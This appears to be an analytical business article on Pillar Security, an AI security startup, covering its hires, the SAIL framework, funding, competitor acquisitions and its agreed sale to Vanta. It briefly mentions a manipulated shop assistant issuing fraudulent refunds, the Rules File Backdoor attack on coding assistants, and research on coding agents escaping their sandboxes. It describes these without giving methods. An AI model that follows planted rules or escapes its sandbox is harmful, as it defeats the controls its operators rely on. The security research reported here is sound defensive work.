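At its launch, Pillar had about ten employees, $9 million and a plan to triple its staff by the end of 2025. About 19 months later, the founders announced that they had agreed to sell the company.

### Two hires from RiskIQ

In August 2025 Jenna Raby became Pillar's senior vice president of growth. She had spent 15 years in cybersecurity, including at RiskIQ, Pillar investor Elias Manousos's former company. Brandon Dixon, another RiskIQ veteran, joined in September. Lead investors often help small startups find senior people, so Manousos probably played a part in both appointments, though neither Pillar nor Raby credited him.

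By Raby's account, RiskIQ let businesses see everything they had on the internet as an attacker would. Pillar's inventory of AI models and agents applies much the same idea inside a company, which made the RiskIQ experience relevant.

Raby (2025), in *Why I'm Joining Pillar Security*, argued that the main risk in AI lies in how a system behaves, and that Pillar could catch "agentic drift", a departure from an agent's normal behavior. For example, if the online shop's assistant normally refunded one order in fifty but suddenly refunded one in five, Pillar could notice and step in. This check is sensible, and it works even if nobody can recognize the sentence that misled the model. But Raby overstated the case by describing security that predicts attacks and deals with them before they do harm. The refund rate changes only after the shop has paid some bad refunds, and one large fraudulent payment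 might barely move it. A faulty batch of coffee machines would also raise the rate without any attack.

### The SAIL framework

On July 2, 2025, Sarig and Karliner introduced the SAIL (Secure AI Lifecycle) framework, a guide for organizations securing their AI systems. According to Raby, it takes them through finding, evaluating and protecting their AI. These steps closely match Pillar's inventory, red teaming and guardrails, so a company that followed SAIL would want roughly what Pillar sells. SAIL is therefore marketing as well as guidance, though that does not make its advice wrong.

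Pillar also recruited outsiders to work on it. Pillar's home page names 28 individual contributors, ten of whom are chief information security officers or hold a variant of that title, such as deputy. The list includes Dixon and at least two customers, Tomer Maman of Similarweb and Sean Wright, whose testimonials for Pillar's product appear on the same page. It gives job titles but not what each person contributed.

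Another contributor, James Berthoty, runs the analyst firm Latio. In September 2026 Pillar announced that Latio had named it a "technical innovator" in a market report. Berthoty already had a connection to Pillar, though the recognition may well be deserved.

In *Pillar Security Named as a 2026 Gartner® Cool Vendor*, Karliner and Sarig (2026) write that a Gartner report of July 1 highlighted SAIL along with Pillar's guardrails and its RedGraph testing tool. Gartner states in its standard disclaimer that it does not endorse the companies it covers. The listing shows that Pillar had become visible to the analysts whom large companies consult, but it gives little information about how well the product works.

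A week later Pillar released SAIL 2.0. Its title describes a guide to secure AI agents, whereas the first version's referred to AI systems. Sarig's articles had already shifted their emphasis in the same way.

### A research team

Sarig wrote most of Pillar's blog posts in 2024. Ariel Fogel was first listed as an author on the blog in July 2025, Dan Lisichkin in August and Eilon Cohen in December. These three wrote everything the company labeled as research in 2026, often several pieces a month.

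Much of the researchers' work followed on from the Rules File Backdoor, Karliner's attack on coding assistants. In July 2026 they published *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a seven-part series on ways that coding agents, including Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Antigravity, could get out of the sandboxes meant to contain them. In another post, they reported a flaw in n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, that let a stranger run commands on an n8n server through a contact form without logging in.

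These findings support the founders' view that agents are dangerous, since a hijacked agent that escapes its sandbox can do far more damage. But many of the weaknesses seem to be in the ordinary software around the model. One post in the series describes a weakness that arises because a folder used by the version control program Git can have any name. Conventional application security already deals with this kind of oversight.

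Pillar also released its RedGraph product in December 2025, protection for AI coding agents in February 2026, and a version for the automated systems that build and release software in May. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Wiz, a large cloud security company.

### Staff and money

When Refresh Miami interviewed Sarig, Pillar had about 20 employees, short of the goal of 30 that Wrobel had reported. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in the second half of 2025 or very early in 2026, because it treats agents that browse the web and read email as the next shift in security. By February 2026 Pillar was already selling a product for coding agents, and in April it made agents the theme of the whole company. This evidence is weak, since Sarig had been writing about agents since 2024. If the dating is right, Pillar had roughly doubled in size by around the time it had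 planned to have tripled.

Pillar was also preparing its Series A at the time of the interview, but the round probably did not take place. Startups usually announce new funding. Pillar announced its seed round, partnerships and awards on its blog but posted nothing there about a Series A before the sale.

The seed money would have been running down by then. A 20-person security company might spend $4 million or $5 million a year, mostly on salaries. At that rate $9 million lasts about two years, which would take Pillar to the spring of 2027, or later if customers were paying well. These rough guesses suggest that the founders needed a new round or a buyer by about the end of 2026.

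How much customers paid is hard to judge. Pillar lists its platform on Amazon's AWS cloud marketplace at $175,000 for a 12-month contract. Big buyers usually negotiate, and the price rises with the amount they commit to. In August 2025 the newspaper Calcalist put the revenue of Israeli startups like Pillar at under $10 million each. At the list price, that would mean fewer than 58 contracts, and a company of 20 people probably had far fewer.

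### The founders' titles

At the launch, Sarig was chief executive and Karliner was chief technology officer, and Refresh Miami gave them the same titles. By July 2026, Pillar Security's page about its founders had two sets of profiles, one with those titles and another that listed Karliner as chief executive and Sarig as chief product officer.

The second set looks newer. It contains two copies of Sarig's biography, and one still has the title "Chief Executive Officer", as if someone had adapted the old profile and missed a line. Sarig's background in product management would also suit the title in the second set. But Pillar never announced a change on its blog, and a web designer could have prepared the new profiles for a change that the founders later dropped. It is not possible to tell whether they swapped roles, or when.

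### Buyers for similar startups

While Pillar was hiring, larger companies were buying its competitors.

| Date | Buyer | Startup | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | $500 million |
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $700 million |
| May 2025 | Tenable | Apex Security | over $105 million |
| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million |
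| December 2026 | F5 | Zenity | $700 million to $900 million |

Apex and Prompt resembled Pillar most. Both were Israeli companies founded in 2023 that monitored how businesses used AI and blocked uses that broke the rules. Apex had raised only $8.6 million before Tenable bought it for over $105 million, according to Calcalist's *Tenable acquires Sam Altman-backed Apex for over $105 million*. Globes' *Tenable acquires Israeli AI cybersecurity co Apex* reports $7 million in funding and a price of about $100 million. Prompt had raised $23 million. Investors valued it at $60 million in November 2024, and it sold for at least four times that nine months later, according to Globes' *SentinelOne to buy Israeli startup Prompt Security for $300m* (2025).

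On August 6, 2025, the day after SentinelOne announced the Prompt deal, Calcalist's *M&A spotlight shifts to Lasso, Aim, and Pillar* named Lasso Security, Aim Security and Pillar as the most talked-about acquisition targets. It reported that all three had received offers and that the interested companies included Check Point, Zscaler and F5. The article did not match buyers to startups or name its sources, so the offer to Pillar could have been anything from a firm price to an exploratory conversation. Check Point owned Perimeter 81, where Sarig had worked.

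If Pillar did have an offer, the founders turned it down or let it lapse. Calcalist noted that many funds would welcome quick sales but that some founders were reluctant to sell so early. The growing market was a reason to wait. Karliner and Sarig cited a Gartner forecast that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026 to $51.3 billion. The risk of waiting was that the large security companies would each buy one startup, or build their own product, and stop looking for startups to buy.

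Zenity, a Tel Aviv company that secures AI agents, is an example of how waiting could bring a higher price. It raised money at a valuation of $500 million in August 2026, and less than four months later F5 agreed to buy it. Deutscher (2026) reports a price of $700 million in *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M*, while Gilad (2026) reports $900 million in the Hebrew article *אקזיט סייבר*. Both figures are well above the prices paid for Apex and Prompt. But Zenity was older than Pillar, and a table like this one leaves out startups that waited and then failed to find a buyer.

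The purchases also go against Sarig and Karliner's original argument that AI needed a security layer of its own. Matan Derman, Apex's chief executive, explained the sale to Tenable by saying that customers should manage AI risk "not as a silo, but as part of their broader environment". Two weeks before Pillar announced its own sale, the trade site Help Net Security published *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), an interview with Jonathan Care, an analyst at KuppingerCole. As its title indicates, Care expected larger products to absorb much of the field. Businesses did want new tools for AI, as the founders had predicted, but it was less clear that they wanted to buy them from another supplier.

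### The agreement with Vanta

On November 9, 2026, Sarig and Karliner announced the sale in a blog post titled *Vanta to Acquire Pillar Security: Building Trust in AI, Together*. The post describes an agreement, and there is no confirmation that the two companies have completed the sale.

Vanta was not among the suitors that Calcalist had named. The buyers in the table sell security or network products, while Vanta helps businesses prove that they are secure. Before a hospital buys software from a small supplier, for example, it usually asks for evidence that the supplier protects its data, such as an auditor's report. Vanta's software connects to the supplier's systems, collects much of that evidence automatically and helps answer the hospital's questions.

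Vanta is also far larger than Pillar. In April 2026, it had $300 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) and a valuation of $4.15 billion (Lazarus, 2026, *Vanta hits $300 million ARR as ‘shadow AI’ explodes across corporate America*). By November, it had more than 20,000 customers, according to *Vanta Wants ‘Black Belt Ninjas In Security And GRC’* (Fairfield, 2026), published the day after the Pillar announcement.

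Vanta is probably interested in Pillar in large part because of "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without their security team's knowledge. A company cannot truthfully tell its customers how it controls AI if it does not know what AI it has. Pillar's inventory addresses that problem, and its platform already turned inventories and test results into reports for auditors. The hospital could then ask which AI agents handle patient records and get an answer based on a scan, whereas today the answer might be based on somebody's memory.

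The fit is less obvious for Pillar's guardrails, which have to inspect live traffic and block some of it within moments, a much less forgiving task than collecting evidence for an audit. But Vanta had shown some interest in this area. According to Vanta's *Company news*, by July 2026 it had donated AARM, a specification for protecting AI agents while they run, to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. It had also bought small companies before, including Riskey, whose technology it wanted for continuous checks on suppliers.

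Price could be an obstacle. Dividing Vanta's April revenue by its November customer count gives about $15,000 per customer a year. The true average is probably somewhat higher, since revenue will have grown in between, but Pillar's list price is still around ten times as much. Vanta could sell Pillar's full platform only to its largest customers, or put a simpler version, perhaps just the inventory, into the product every customer buys.

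The price Vanta agreed to pay is unclear. Apex and Prompt each sold for 11 or 12 times the money they had raised, and the same multiple would put Pillar at around $100 million, though this is a very loose guide. Buyers were paying more for agent security by late 2026, as the Zenity deal shows, but Pillar had grown more slowly than planned and had not announced a Series A, so it may have been in a weak position to bargain. The closing date and Vanta's plans for Pillar's employees, Tel Aviv base and name are also unclear.
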